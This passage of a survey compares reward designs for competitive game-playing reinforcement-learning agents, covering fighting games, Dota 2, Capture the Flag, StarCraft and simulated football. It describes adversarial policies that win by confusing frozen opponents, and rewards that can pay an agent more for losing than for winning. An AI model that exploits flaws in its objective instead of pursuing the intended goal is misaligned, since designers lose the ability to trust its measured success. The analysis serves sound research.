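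Agents can also miss a useful move after they have learned to compete. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) trained agents on a simple fighting game with a reward of +10 for a win, −10 for a defeat and 0 if time ran out, and used no designed reward. After 25 million steps, agents from all four training methods won roughly 85–95% of matches against an opponent that moved at random.

However, they almost never used one of the game's strongest attacks. To perform it, an agent must hold the attack button for 15 steps and then press forward or back. Random play produces this sequence about 0.001% of the time. Agents using one method briefly learned the attack and then stopped using it. When McDonald and colleagues added actions that made charging easier, agents used the attack much more, but their win rate against the random opponent stayed about the same.

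Another problem is that strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If an agent mostly plays rock, its opponent learns paper, the agent learns scissors, and the opponent learns rock. Each new strategy beats the one before, but neither player becomes harder to beat overall. *ShuttleArena* (2026), about simulated badminton, warns that an agent can improve against its current opponents while getting worse against an older style.

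In long runs, Bansal and colleagues saw win rates rise and fall as agents adapted to each other. Some agents did well against their training partner but not against agents from other runs. Training three policies together, with each facing past and present versions of all three, produced stronger humanoid wrestlers but made little difference for ants.

A high win rate against other trained agents can therefore hide a weakness. McDonald and colleagues tested for this by freezing each finished agent and training a new opponent to beat it. The frozen agents rarely won. Agents trained with one method, EMAgnet, did better than two of the other groups in direct matches but lost the most consistently to the opponents trained to beat them.

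### Opponents that won by confusing the other agent

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) ran the same kind of test on the agents that Bansal and colleagues had released. They froze each agent and trained an opponent against it, with a positive reward for winning, a negative one for losing or drawing, and none for movement. The new opponents trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the original agents' training.

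In You Shall Not Pass, the usual blocker stopped the runner in 47% of matches, and the new blocker stopped it in 86%. The new blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner now won 99% of its matches against the new blocker but lost 78% against the usual one, more than before. The new blocker had been winning because the sight of its body made the runner move badly. Unfamiliarity alone did not cause this, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time.

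The method worked less reliably in sumo, where a wrestler loses if it falls. The new humanoid wrestlers learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three original wrestlers fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle its kneeling opponent. Against the other two, the new wrestlers won 62% and 45% of matches, less often than the best of the ordinary opponents did. New wrestlers with ant bodies did much worse.

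These results show that a correct result reward does not make an agent robust. The runner's reward correctly measured whether it got across, but the runner had trained against a limited range of opponents, none of which lay on the ground in that way. Changing the opponents helped somewhat. After extra training against the new blocker, the runner lost to it only about 10% of the time, but it forgot how to play against the usual blocker. A runner trained against both kept most of its skill. Gleave and colleagues then trained more blockers against the improved runners, and these won at least as often as the first new blocker had, by tripping the runner.

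McDonald and colleagues saw a similar gap in their fighting game. As their agents improved, they became less likely to attack an opponent that stood still, so more of those matches ran out of time. The reward didn't encourage this, because a win was worth 10 and running out of time was worth nothing. It probably happened because opponents in self-play seldom stood still, so the agents had little practice at starting a fight.

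The second lesson is that an agent can win without playing well. The new blocker did what its reward encouraged, and it did not exploit an error in the simulator. The reward was correctly specified for Gleave and colleagues, who wanted to find weaknesses, but it would be misspecified for someone who wanted a blocker that knew how to block.

The exact rules mattered. Under the rewards in Bansal and colleagues' paper, a blocker that was lying down at the end would have received 0 instead of +1,000. Under their sumo rules, a wrestler that fell before its opponent touched it drew the match, while Gleave and colleagues counted this as a defeat. Leaving out the movement reward may have helped the new blockers too, because it left them with no incentive to learn to stand.

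### Damage as a substitute for winning

Fighting video games offer a designer an obvious intermediate reward, since each player has a health bar and loses when it is empty. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, built a set of training environments from five such games, including Street Fighter II. Agents see the same images as human players. Li and colleagues first considered a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, but report that standard algorithms could not learn to play well from it. They therefore added a reward for damage. Apart from a scaling factor, an agent's total reward for a round is

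λ × (damage dealt) − (damage taken) + bonus

The weight λ controls how aggressive the agent is. Li and colleagues set it to 3 in three of the games and 1 in the other two. The bonus is positive for the winner and negative for the loser, and its size grows with the winner's remaining health.

Li and colleagues write that this reward agrees with the win rate, meaning that the policy that wins always has the higher expected reward. This is true for a single round. If both players start with equal health and the one with more health left wins, the winner must have dealt more damage than it took, so it gets more reward than the loser for any positive λ.

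Over many rounds, the player who wins more often can still earn less reward. Suppose both players start each round with 100 points of health and λ is 3. Player A wins six rounds out of ten with 10 points left each time, and loses the other four without landing a blow. Before the bonus, A earns a total reward of 860 and B earns 2,220. The bonus widens the gap because B's wins are more decisive, unless the bonus also includes a large fixed amount for winning.

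An agent can even earn more from a defeat than from a win. If it deals 20 points of damage, takes none and wins when time runs out, it earns 60. If it instead deals 95 and gets knocked out, it earns 285 − 100 = 185. Adding the winner's remaining health to the winner's reward and subtracting it from the loser's changes these totals to 160 and 180, so the defeat still earns more. With λ at 1 and the same adjustment, the win earns 120 and the defeat −10.

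The damage terms have the form of an undiscounted change in potential, where the potential is the agent's own health minus λ times its opponent's. But the reward doesn't subtract the remaining potential at the end of the round, so the final health totals remain part of the agent's return. When λ is 3, the players' rewards also don't add up to zero, because both gain reward if they exchange equal blows. *DIAMBRA Arena* (2022), another set of fighting games, avoids this by making one player's reward the negative of the other's.

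These weights also affect behaviour in other games. In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the designers changed the relative value of each player's health and the penalties for time and distance to produce aggressive, balanced and defensive fighters. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) describes agents with small rewards for health and a win reward weighted at 100. These agents still tended to "cling to life" in lost positions by using moves that restored their health.

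With the damage reward and increasingly difficult opponents, Li and colleagues trained an agent that beat each of Street Fighter's 12 computer-controlled characters almost every time and completed the whole game in more than 60% of attempts. Matches between learning agents were harder. Li and colleagues compared five training methods, then trained a new opponent against the best agents from each, and these opponents won between 88% and 100% of their matches. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by blocking and using well-timed low kicks. The damage reward helped the agents learn the game, but they had the same kind of weakness that Gleave and colleagues had found. Ding, who worked on FightLadder, includes FightLadder in the 2026 thesis with the same reward formula.

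McDonald and colleagues showed that in a simpler fighting game, a reward based on the match result can be enough for agents to start learning. The game was also easier for their agents to interpret, because they received positions, speeds and other measurements instead of images.

Human examples can also bring an agent to the point where it can compete. In *Faynt*, Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026) trained agents for Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a stage. The agents first learned to imitate players in about 840,000 recorded matches. They then practised by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for taking a life and 0.01 for each point of damage. Smaller terms rewarded approaching the opponent and penalised staying far from the stage. Another penalty applied if a player grabbed the edge of the stage while a vulnerable opponent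 was on the stage side of it. Each player's reward was its own total minus its opponent's, so the two rewards always added up to zero. The practice games had no end point, so the agents never received a reward for winning a whole match.

The better of the two agents won 240 of 244 games against 14 earlier programs when both sides used the same character. It had practised with only one character during reinforcement learning, but it could play all 26 because it had seen them in the human matches. The earlier programs reacted 21 or 24 frames (about 0.35 or 0.4 seconds) late, while the new agent had no added delay. Janati and colleagues did not measure how much this helped, although the agent also won all 68 games against a version of one of those programs that had no delay.

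## Dota 2 and Capture the Flag: credit for a result many minutes away

Dota 2 is an online video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A match usually lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions in April 2019, chose an action every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 times a match. An agent rewarded only for winning must work out which of its actions helped, which researchers call the credit assignment problem.

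Three projects of 2018 and 2019 dealt differently with the long delay between an action and the result of the match. OpenAI rewarded OpenAI Five for earning gold, destroying buildings and much else on the way to a win. DeepMind trained agents for Capture the Flag with a training process that set how much each event was worth. For AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, DeepMind kept the match result as the main reward and used records of human games to guide what the agent tried.

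### How much a distant win counts

With γ = 0.998, a reward's weight halves with every 346 steps of delay, or 46 seconds. A 45-minute match lasts 58 half-lives, so at the start a win counts about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ times as much as an immediate reward of the same size. With γ = 0.9997, the half-life is about five minutes and the win counts about 0.002 times as much. OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during a training run, which multiplies the weight of the result at the start of the match by about 10¹⁵.

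Even so, 0.002 is very little. OpenAI Five received a reward of 5 for a win and 0.006 for each unit of gold, so at the start a win 45 minutes away was worth about as much as two units of gold now. The agent could hardly learn how to open a match from the bonus for winning, so it had to learn that from rewards that came sooner.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the effect of the discount factor with a horizon:

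H = T/(1 − γ)

Here T is the game time that passes in one step. A reward H away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The horizon H is 67 seconds for γ = 0.998 and a little over seven minutes for γ = 0.9997.

OpenAI tested whether the horizon mattered by taking an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continuing its training with several other horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the original agent, up to the longest they tried (6–12 minutes), though the gains shrank. They used a skilled agent because they did not expect a beginner to plan far ahead.

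OpenAI Five's horizon grew from 60 to 840 seconds over its training. At 840 seconds, a win 45 minutes away counts about 0.04 times as much as an immediate one. The last part of the increase seems to have been unnecessary, because a second agent, Rerun, trained from scratch with a horizon that stopped at 360 seconds and won more than 98% of its matches against the final OpenAI Five.

### OpenAI Five's reward

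Each player in Dota 2 controls a hero. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing enemy heroes and creeps, the computer-controlled soldiers that march towards each base. A player gets a creep's gold by landing the last hit, and can deny the enemy gold by killing a friendly creep first. Towers and barracks protect each team's ancient, the building that the other team must destroy to win.

The designers wrote the reward at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and later made only minor changes. Berner and colleagues list these weights:

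| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | Whole team |
| Damage to the ancient, from full health to none | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a tower (tiers 1 to 4) | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | Whole team |
| Destroying a shrine; a barracks | 2.25; 6 | Whole team |
| Unlocking "mega" creeps by destroying every enemy barracks | 4 | Whole team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a hero | 5 | Whole team |
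| Death of the courier that carries items | −2 | Whole team |
| Each unit of experience; of gold gained | 0.002; 0.006 | One hero |
| Each unit of gold spent without using the courier | 0.0006 | One hero |
| Change in health; in mana, which powers spells | 2; 0.75 (times the fraction gained or lost) | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Last hit; deny | −0.16; 0.15 | One hero |
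| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | One hero |

Kills and last hits also bring gold and experience, which earn rewards of their own. The designers thought those rewards were too high for these two events, so they added penalties to reduce them. A last hit still earned a net reward of about 0.4.

Some rewards came gradually. A team earned two thirds of the reward for destroying a building as the building lost health, and the rest when it fell. The reward for a hero's health followed a curve that made the hero more careful when it was close to death, because losing the second half of its health reduced the reward by about two and a half times as much as losing the first half.

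The bonus for winning was small compared with the other rewards. Each team has six barracks, so destroying them all earned 36 before any adjustment. Darwin United's designers made each achievement worth more than all the lesser ones combined. OpenAI Five's reward had no such ranking and relied instead on the fact that teams that destroy buildings and collect gold usually win.

The designers then adjusted these rewards in three ways. First, they subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that equal gains cancel out. Otherwise, both teams could earn high rewards by collecting gold peacefully for the whole match. FightLadder's reward lacked this correction, so its two fighters could both gain from exchanging equal blows.

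The second adjustment reduced the rewards for events late in the match. Heroes grow so powerful that the last stages produce far more gold and kills than the opening, and training would otherwise concentrate on those stages. The designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes into the match. Gold collected at 45 minutes earned a tenth of its original reward. Destroying all six barracks at 30 minutes would still earn about 7.8, more than the reward for winning.

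The third adjustment, which the designers called team spirit, shared rewards among teammates. If ρᵢ is what hero i earned and ρ̄ is the average for its team, the hero received

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing. With τ = 0, it keeps the whole reward. With τ = 0.3, it receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. The team's total is the same every time.

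Sharing rewards gives a hero a reason to help teammates, but it makes learning harder because the hero also receives rewards for things it had no part in. The designers therefore raised the degree of sharing, τ, from 0.3 to 1 during training. In small experiments, agents with no sharing learned fastest at first, but agents with τ at 0.3 or 0.5 soon overtook them. Berner and colleagues expected full sharing to work best later because it matches the team's goal, but these experiments covered only early training.

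The OpenAI researchers modelled the whole reward loosely on potential-based shaping and note that its guarantees do not apply. One reason, shown in the table, is that a hero kept its reward for gold even after spending or losing the gold, whereas potential-based shaping would have subtracted that reward.

### Training on wins and losses alone

OpenAI ran two experiments without the designed terms. In the first, described in 2018, the reward for an agent playing one-against-one matches depended only on whether it won or lost. The agent learned about ten times more slowly than usual and stopped improving for a while partway through training. It reached 70 on TrueSkill, a rating scale similar to Elo, which is the level of semi-professional players. The best agent with designed rewards reached 90.

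Berner and colleagues repeated the test on a small scale with full teams of five. They lengthened the horizon from 180 seconds to an hour, so a win 45 minutes away kept almost half its full weight. The agent reached 155 on the project's later rating system, where a program with hand-written rules scored 100. A gap of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of matches, so the agent beat that program consistently. But it needed much more practice than an agent trained with the designed reward. OpenAI Five passed 250 after far more training.

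The result surprised the researchers. It contrasts with Bansal and colleagues' work, in which simulated wrestlers and runners had to learn the basics from a movement reward before they could learn from match results. The game probably explains some of the difference, because creeps march on both bases and attack buildings whatever the heroes do. A match between two unskilled teams can therefore still have a winner, unlike a race between two beginners.

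The agent trained only on results seemed weaker in the opening and better at coordinating fights near the end. This makes sense if learning begins with the actions closest to the reward.

### Style, errors and terms that nobody needed

Berner and colleagues write that the shaped reward likely influenced OpenAI Five's style of play. Early in training, it preferred large group fights to gathering resources, and it either won in under 20 minutes or lost slowly. Later it played more like humans, although it still moved its heroes around the map more often and used items and powerful abilities more readily than they do. The claim about the reward is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require training equally strong agents with different rewards and comparing how they play.

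There is better evidence that the reward left out part of what makes a team win. While fixing another problem, a researcher set 128 of the agent's learned parameters to zero and found that the modified agent won about 55% of matches against the original. Both versions earned about the same designed reward, which the researchers believe is why training had not found the improvement.

The version of OpenAI's agent that defeated amateur teams in 2018 did so despite a bug that gave it a large negative reward for reaching level 25. *jsevillamol's shortform*, a collection of short forum posts, presents this success as evidence against the common belief that small mistakes in a goal grow worse under training, but calls it "hardly conclusive". That caution is right, because level 25 was then the highest level and heroes reach it only in long matches, so an agent that usually won quickly would rarely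 have met the penalty. OpenAI also fixed several bugs together, so its comparison does not show the effect of this one.

Some of the reward terms the designers wrote turned out to be unnecessary. At one stage the agents stayed together in one lane, one of the three main paths between the bases, and gave up the resources in the others. The designers then assigned heroes to lanes at random during training and penalised them for leaving, but later testing showed little benefit. The designers had also written a reward for creep blocking, in which a hero slows its own creeps by walking in front of them. A two-against-two agent learned the technique without that reward when a team member left it training during his holiday.

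### Capture the Flag: learning the weights

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, looked for a way to avoid setting such weights by hand. Their agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two play on a randomly generated map, and each tries to take the other's flag and bring it back to its own. Players can tag opponents to send them back to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

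A five-minute game of Capture the Flag is much shorter than a game of Dota 2, but the agents discounted future rewards steeply. They acted 15 times a second and used γ = 0.99, so a reward's weight halved with every 4.6 seconds of delay. At the first of the 4,500 steps, the result had a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

The game awards points for some events and shows them on a scoreboard. Jaderberg and colleagues gave each agent its own reward for each of 13 events:

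| Event | Points in the standard game | Sign of the agent's own reward |
|---|---|---|
| The player captures the flag | 6 | + |
| A teammate captures the flag | 5 | + |
| The player tags the opponent carrying the flag | 2 | + |
| The player picks up the flag, returns it, or tags an opponent without it | 1 each | + |
| A teammate picks up or returns the flag | 0 | + |
| An opponent tags the player, with or without the flag | 0 | − |
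| Opponents capture, pick up or return the flag | 0 | − |

The standard points are a poor measure of winning because they don't go down when the opponents make captures. A player whose teammate makes three captures in a 3–5 loss gets 15 points for those captures, while a player who makes the only capture in a 1–0 win gets 6 points for it.

Thirty agents trained at the same time, with random starting sizes for their rewards. Learning took place on two levels. On the first, each agent changed its policy to maximise its own discounted reward,

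Σₜ γᵗ w(ρₜ)

where ρₜ identifies the event at step t, if there was one, and w(ρₜ) is the agent's reward for it. On the second, population-based training adjusted w to raise the probability of winning. From time to time, the training program compared two agents by their estimated chance of beating each other. If one was clearly worse, it copied the other's policy, rewards and learning settings. The program then gave each copied reward or setting a 5% chance of changing, usually by 20% up or down. It waited 1,000 games before changing that agent again, so that the agent had time to learn with the new values.

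The match result therefore determined which rewards survived, even though no agent received the result as a reward. In one agent's history, the reward for picking up the flag had a large weight early in training and a smaller one later, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for opponents capturing the flag both doubled. Nobody had to write this schedule, though it is a sensible one, since a beginner has to learn to fetch the flag before defending matters much.

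The researchers chose the 13 events and decided which were good and which were bad. A 20% change cannot turn a positive number into a negative one, so each reward kept the sign they had given it.

Agents that received only +1, 0 or −1 for the result learned nothing. Those trained in self-play on the standard points improved but stayed below the level of strong human players, while the full agent went well above it. These comparisons overstate the effect of the learned rewards, because the full agent also had a varied population of opponents and a neural network that worked on two timescales. It is also hard to interpret the failure of the agents rewarded only for the result. If they also used γ = 0.99, the result had almost no weight until the last few seconds, whereas the Dota experiment had lengthened the horizon to an hour.

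A fairer comparison comes from a test in which two copies of an agent fetched flags with no opponents, a task that none of these agents had practised:

| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, standard points | 9 |
| Population, standard points | 14 |
| Population, learned rewards | 23 |
| Population, learned rewards and two timescales | 37 |

Only the source of the reward changed between the second and third rows, and the agents collected 9 more flags. Adding the new network then raised the count by another 14. The learned rewards thus helped with a task other than the one used to select them, although the two tasks were closely related.

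Jaderberg and colleagues also tried to find weaknesses by having two professional game testers play against a pair of the agents. On one fixed map, the testers learned to win consistently after six hours by studying the agents' usual routes and planning ways around them. When every match had a new map, they won only 25% of matches.

### AlphaStar: the match result with help from human games

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which each player gathers resources, constructs buildings and commands an army. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave their agent, AlphaStar, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They did not discount this reward because they wanted it to reflect the true goal of winning. A win at the end of a ten-minute match therefore counted in full from the first step.

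Removing the discount does not help an agent discover good strategies. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground troops. If it tries aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training will discourage it from using them again. Building an air force and using it well takes a precise sequence of thousands of steps, which random exploration is very unlikely to produce.

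AlphaStar learned such strategies from 971,000 recorded matches by players in the top 22%. It first learned to predict these players' next actions, and that alone ranked it above 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning then improved it through matches against other agents, with a penalty for straying too far from the human behaviour it had learned.

The full reward also included two terms designed by the researchers. In some matches, the training program picked a strategy from a human game and rewarded the agent for following it. One term measured how closely the agent matched the human player's first 20 buildings and units, in order. The other compared everything the agent had built or researched with the human player's list. Each term was active with a probability of 25%.

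Vinyals and colleagues tested these uses of human data in a simpler version of the project, with one map and one type of army. Their ratings start from zero for a program that never acts:

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
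| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

In this experiment, an agent trained on the result reward alone scored lower than the game's own "very easy" opponent, which scored 418. Starting from human play and then training freely added only 84 points to imitation, while the penalty added another 380. The agent evidently needed the human games throughout its training as well as at the start. The designed rewards added 140 points, a useful but much smaller gain.

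In the full project, AlphaStar also trained against agents trained to find and exploit its weaknesses. It finished above 99.8% of ranked human players. OpenAI Five had won 99.4% of 7,257 public matches, but it played a reduced game with 17 of the 117 heroes and used hand-written rules to buy items.

### What each method cost, and what came later

The projects measured their computing in different ways, so the bottom row of this table does not rank them:

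| | OpenAI Five | Capture the Flag | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Design** | 21 reward weights and three adjustments | 13 events and their signs | Ways to measure how closely play follows a human strategy |
| **Human games** | Only to vary the items that heroes bought in training | None | 971,000 |
| **Computing** | About 770 petaflop/s-days for learning updates, over ten months | 30 agents, each playing about 450,000 matches | 12 agents, each using 32 specialised processors for 44 days |

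A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The figure for OpenAI Five excludes the computing used to run the matches, and Berner and colleagues estimate that the learning updates accounted for only about 30% of the cost. Rerun needed about 150 petaflop/s-days because it used the final version of the game and of the neural network from the start. Even with a detailed designed reward, training took an enormous amount of computing.

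Each method is hard to reuse for a different reason. A designer would have to write new weights to use OpenAI Five's method in another game. Population-based training can find the weights, but it needs a list of useful events and enough computing power to train many agents at once. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their use of imitation suits only games with many human examples.

Later projects have used parts of all three systems. Researchers have evolved reward weights for simulated footballers. Li and colleagues' 2024 fighting-game agent relied on a designed reward, as OpenAI Five did, and Janati and colleagues' 2026 fighting-game agent began by imitating people, as AlphaStar did.

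## Football: goals compared with rewards for approaching a goal

Football agents rarely score early in training, but before a goal, a player nearly always reaches the ball and the ball moves up the pitch. Most designers have rewarded one or both of these events. Some also trained the same agents on goals alone, which allows several direct comparisons between the two kinds of reward.

### One simulator with two rewards

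*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) presents a simulator of eleven-a-side football with offsides, fouls and cards. A match lasts 3,000 steps, or five minutes at ten steps a second. The agent controls one player at a time, and scripted rules move the teammates. The scripted opponent has three standard strengths, which differ in how fast it reacts and makes decisions.

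The simulator has two built-in rewards. SCORING gives +1 for a goal and −1 for conceding one. CHECKPOINT gives these rewards too, and adds a designed reward for moving the ball toward the opponent's goal. It divides the opponent's half into ten regions by distance from the goal, and the team earns 0.1 the first time it holds the ball in each. When the team scores, it also receives 0.1 for every region it has not yet reached, so scoring from a distance does not reduce its total reward.

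Without discounting, the two rewards give these totals for a match:

| Match | SCORING | CHECKPOINT |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0, never reaching any region | 0 | 0 |
| 0–0, reaching all ten regions | 0 | 1 |
| 0–1 defeat, reaching all ten regions | −1 | 0 |
| 1–0 win with a long shot | 1 | 2 |
| 3–0 win | 3 | 4 |

A team that advances through all ten regions without scoring earns 1.0, the value of one goal, and then nothing more for keeping the ball near the goal. The reward for the 1990s football agent that touched the ball over and over had no such limit. Once a team has scored or reached all ten regions, CHECKPOINT and SCORING give it the same rewards for the rest of the match.

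The bonus can still distort the objective. A team that loses 0–1 after reaching every region gets the same total reward as a team that draws 0–0 without advancing. If a cautious team would never reach the regions, attacking raises its total reward even when this worsens its average result by almost one goal per match. But the distortion cannot exceed the value of one goal, because each region is rewarded only once. Every team that scores at least once gets the full bonus, so it makes no difference when comparing teams that score.

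Kurach and colleagues trained three standard algorithms with each reward. PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly, while Ape-X DQN learns Q-values. The results below are average goal differences over five training runs, and they leave out the bonus:

| Algorithm and training steps | Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 50 million | SCORING | 0.09 | −0.84 | −1.39 |
| | CHECKPOINT | 8.71 | 1.11 | −0.75 |
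| IMPALA, 500 million | SCORING | 5.14 | −0.36 | −0.47 |
| | CHECKPOINT | 12.83 | 5.54 | 3.15 |
| Ape-X DQN, 500 million | SCORING | 8.16 | 2.01 | 0.27 |
| | CHECKPOINT | 7.06 | 2.18 | 1.20 |

PPO and IMPALA did much better with CHECKPOINT than with SCORING at nearly every level. For Ape-X DQN the choice of reward mattered little, and SCORING did slightly better on the easy level. Kurach and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that Ape-X DQN stores its experience, so it can learn from the same rare goal many times. Its discount factor of 0.999 may also have helped, because a goal ten seconds away keeps 90% of its weight, compared with about 50% at IMPALA's 0.993.

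CHECKPOINT did not always help early in training. After 20 million steps on the easy level, IMPALA had a goal difference of −1.00 with CHECKPOINT and −0.01 with SCORING. Kurach and colleagues searched for the best settings separately for each reward, which makes the comparison fairer, but they chose IMPALA's settings based on its results after 500 million steps. The settings for CHECKPOINT included an incentive for varied actions about 170 times as strong as the one for SCORING, which may have slowed learning early on.

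The designer can also make goals more common by starting the agent closer to the goal. The simulator includes 11 short drills, such as running at an empty goal or attacking with three players against one defender and a goalkeeper. PPO and IMPALA learned the empty-goal drills within a million steps with either reward. On the harder drills, the two rewards led to only slightly different results.

Neither reward ensures that an agent can beat unfamiliar opponents. Kurach and colleagues trained one agent against the medium scripted team, which it beat by 4.25 goals on average. They then trained a second agent against a frozen copy of the first. The second agent beat the first by 11.93 goals but lost to the scripted team by 0.27.

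Defenders get even less guidance from goals, because a goal may result from a gap that one player left several seconds earlier. Gu, De Silva and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Contextual Information through Reward Shaping in Multi-Agent Learning*, added a reward based on football analytics for four defenders facing six scripted attackers in the same simulator. At every step, their program calculates

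danger = Σ (value of possession at a point) × (probability that the attackers would control the ball there)

where the sum covers the whole pitch. The defenders earn more when the danger is lower. Against the strongest attackers, they had an average goal difference of −0.15 per episode, compared with −0.40 for defenders trained on goals alone. In one match that Gu and colleagues examined, the defenders trained on goals alone all ran at the player with the ball and left the space behind them open. The test used 32 episodes and a goalkeeper who never moved, so it is modest evidence. The designed reward also required two models of how football works, and calculating it at every step slowed training.

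### A hand-written reward that charges for time

*Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (Samtani, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar, 2021) compared a sparse reward with a much more detailed dense one in a simulated two-a-side game introduced in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019). Each player has a round body with two fixed arms and kicks the ball by spinning. The first goal ends the match.

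The sparse reward is +1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 otherwise. The dense reward uses d, the player's distance from the ball; D₁, the ball's distance from the player's own goal; and D₂, the ball's distance from the opponents' goal. Samtani and colleagues scale these distances to the size of the pitch. Δ is the change since the previous step, and N is the maximum number of steps in a match.

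| Situation | Reward for the step |
|---|---|
| The player has not yet reached the ball | −Δd − 0.1 |
| The player reaches the ball for the first time | N/100 − 0.1 |
| Any later step without a goal | 1.2(ΔD₁ − ΔD₂) − Δd − 0.1 |
| The player's team scores | N/10 |
| The player's team concedes | −N/10 |

Several details prevent the errors of the early agents. The bonus for reaching the ball comes only once. A player that moves away from the ball loses the reward it gained by approaching, so it gains nothing by running in circles as the bicycle did. The factor of 1.2 makes kicking worthwhile. A player that kicks the ball a distance x straight up the pitch loses x because the ball is further from the player, but gains about 2.4x because the ball is further from one goal and closer to the other.

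The charge of 0.1 per step also stops a player from waiting beside the ball. In a match of 600 steps, a goal is worth 60 and the first touch 6. Ignoring discounting and the small distance terms, the totals are:

| What the player's team does | Total |
|---|---|
| Reaches the ball and scores after 200 steps | about 46 |
| Reaches the ball but never scores or concedes | about −54 |
| Never reaches the ball and never concedes | −60 |
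| Concedes almost immediately | about −60 |

Over a full match, the time penalty equals the penalty for conceding a goal, so a team that never touches the ball and draws gets no more reward than one that concedes at the start. This favours attacking, much as the penalty for a draw did in Bansal and colleagues' sumo matches, but under the rules of football a draw is better than a defeat.

Samtani and colleagues trained their agents first alone with a goal, then against one opponent, and then in pairs. The opponents at each new stage were fixed agents from the stage before. Agents with the dense reward had much higher success rates, and in the solo stage some of them scored in every test. Because their opponents already had some skill, the learning agents also trained on a record of those opponents' actions, which raised the success rate in one-against-one matches by 20%.

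The comparison supports the dense reward as a whole but does not show which terms mattered. The rewards also differed in size, as a goal was worth 1 in the sparse version and 60 or more in the dense one. A fairer test would have included a sparse reward of the same size and another with only the time penalty added.

Training took just under 40 million steps in total, less than 0.1% of what Liu and colleagues had needed for the same game. The results were not equivalent, though, because the final opponents for Samtani and colleagues' pairs had never trained with a teammate, and the pairs' coordination was less clear than in the earlier work.

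### Reward weights that change as the team improves

Liu and colleagues had used much simpler terms and let population-based training set their weights. Each player's reward had four parts:

- scoring a goal
- conceding a goal, as a penalty
- the player's speed towards the ball, counted as zero when it moves away
- the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal

The reward for speed towards the ball has the same flaw as the bicycle reward, because a player loses nothing by moving away. Liu and colleagues knew that their designed reward terms would produce bad behaviour if weighted too heavily, and they relied on match results to limit the weights.

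The population had 32 agents. Unlike in Capture the Flag, training also adjusted a separate discount factor for each part of the reward. An agent therefore maximised

Σⱼ αⱼ Σₜ γⱼᵗ rⱼ(t)

where rⱼ(t) is the reward of type j at step t, αⱼ is its weight and γⱼ is its discount factor. An agent can then care about goals far in the future but about approaching the ball only in the next moment.

*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* reports that the weight and discount factor of the reward for approaching the ball fell during training, while the discount factors for goals and for moving the ball towards the goal rose. The penalty for conceding dropped almost to zero early on and increased again towards the end, so the agents learned to attack before they learned to defend.

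At first, both teammates ran at the ball. Later they spread out, and passes of more than ten metres became as common as interceptions over the same distance. In one test, two opponents blocked the player with the ball while a teammate waited on the left or right. After 5 billion steps of training, the player always tried to dribble through. After 80 billion, it passed to whichever side its teammate was on, and in one case received a return pass.

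The reward has no term for passing or working with teammates. The players had a reason to cooperate, since a goal by either counted for both, but they had to learn how. The designed terms made the early stages of this learning much faster. They do not explain the passing, because both terms encourage a player to chase the ball and drive it forward.

It is less clear how much the changing weights contributed. Liu and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, and they added the designed terms only after population-based training. A version with fixed weights would have separated the effect of the terms from the effect of changing their weights. Agents with separate discount factors reached one level of play after 15 billion steps instead of 35 billion, but ended up slightly weaker against the test teams.

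Samtani and colleagues gave their players a reward with a fixed weight for staying close to the ball. After an early dip, these players ran towards the ball increasingly often as training went on, whereas Liu and colleagues' players did so less. The comparison is informal, but both sets of players learned to pass, so a player can keep chasing the ball and still cooperate.

### Players that can fall over

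The players in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) had human-like bodies with 56 joint movements to control. Unlike round players on a flat pitch, they had to learn to stand, and an untrained player could not take a step, let alone score.

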